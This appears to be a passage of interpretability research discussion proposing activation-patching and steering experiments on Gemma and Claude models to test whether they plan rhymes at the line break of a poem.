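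In Gemma 2, patching the whole state at the line break did not affect the 2B model's rhyme, but steering there did affect the 9B model's. Running Jacopin's patching experiment on the 9B model, with the same pairs of poems, could help separate the effect of model size from that of method. If the rhyme changed, the difference between the two models would be real. If it did not, the steering result would probably reflect the strength or direction of the intervention, unless the last word was restoring the original rhyme. Researchers could test for that by copying the states at the last word and the line break, separately and together.

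Gemma-3-27B is a better model for comparing ways of finding features, because whole-state patching has already shown that the line break affects its rhymes. Researchers could look for features there by tracing back from a rhyme and by matching output directions. If only the traced features redirected the rhyme when manipulated at the line break, Jacopin's feature-based null results in small models would be weak evidence.

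The missing experiment for Claude 3.5 Haiku would use two poems whose first lines end in words with similar meanings but different sounds. Researchers would copy the model's whole state at the line break from one poem into the other, then let the model write the full second line. They would remove the first line and the last word of the second, and have an unmodified copy of the model complete what was left. If copying the state made this completion more likely to rhyme with the source poem's first line, the state would have changed the second line's wording as well as its ending, as backward planning requires. Anthropic would have to run this test, because outside researchers do not have access to the model's activations.
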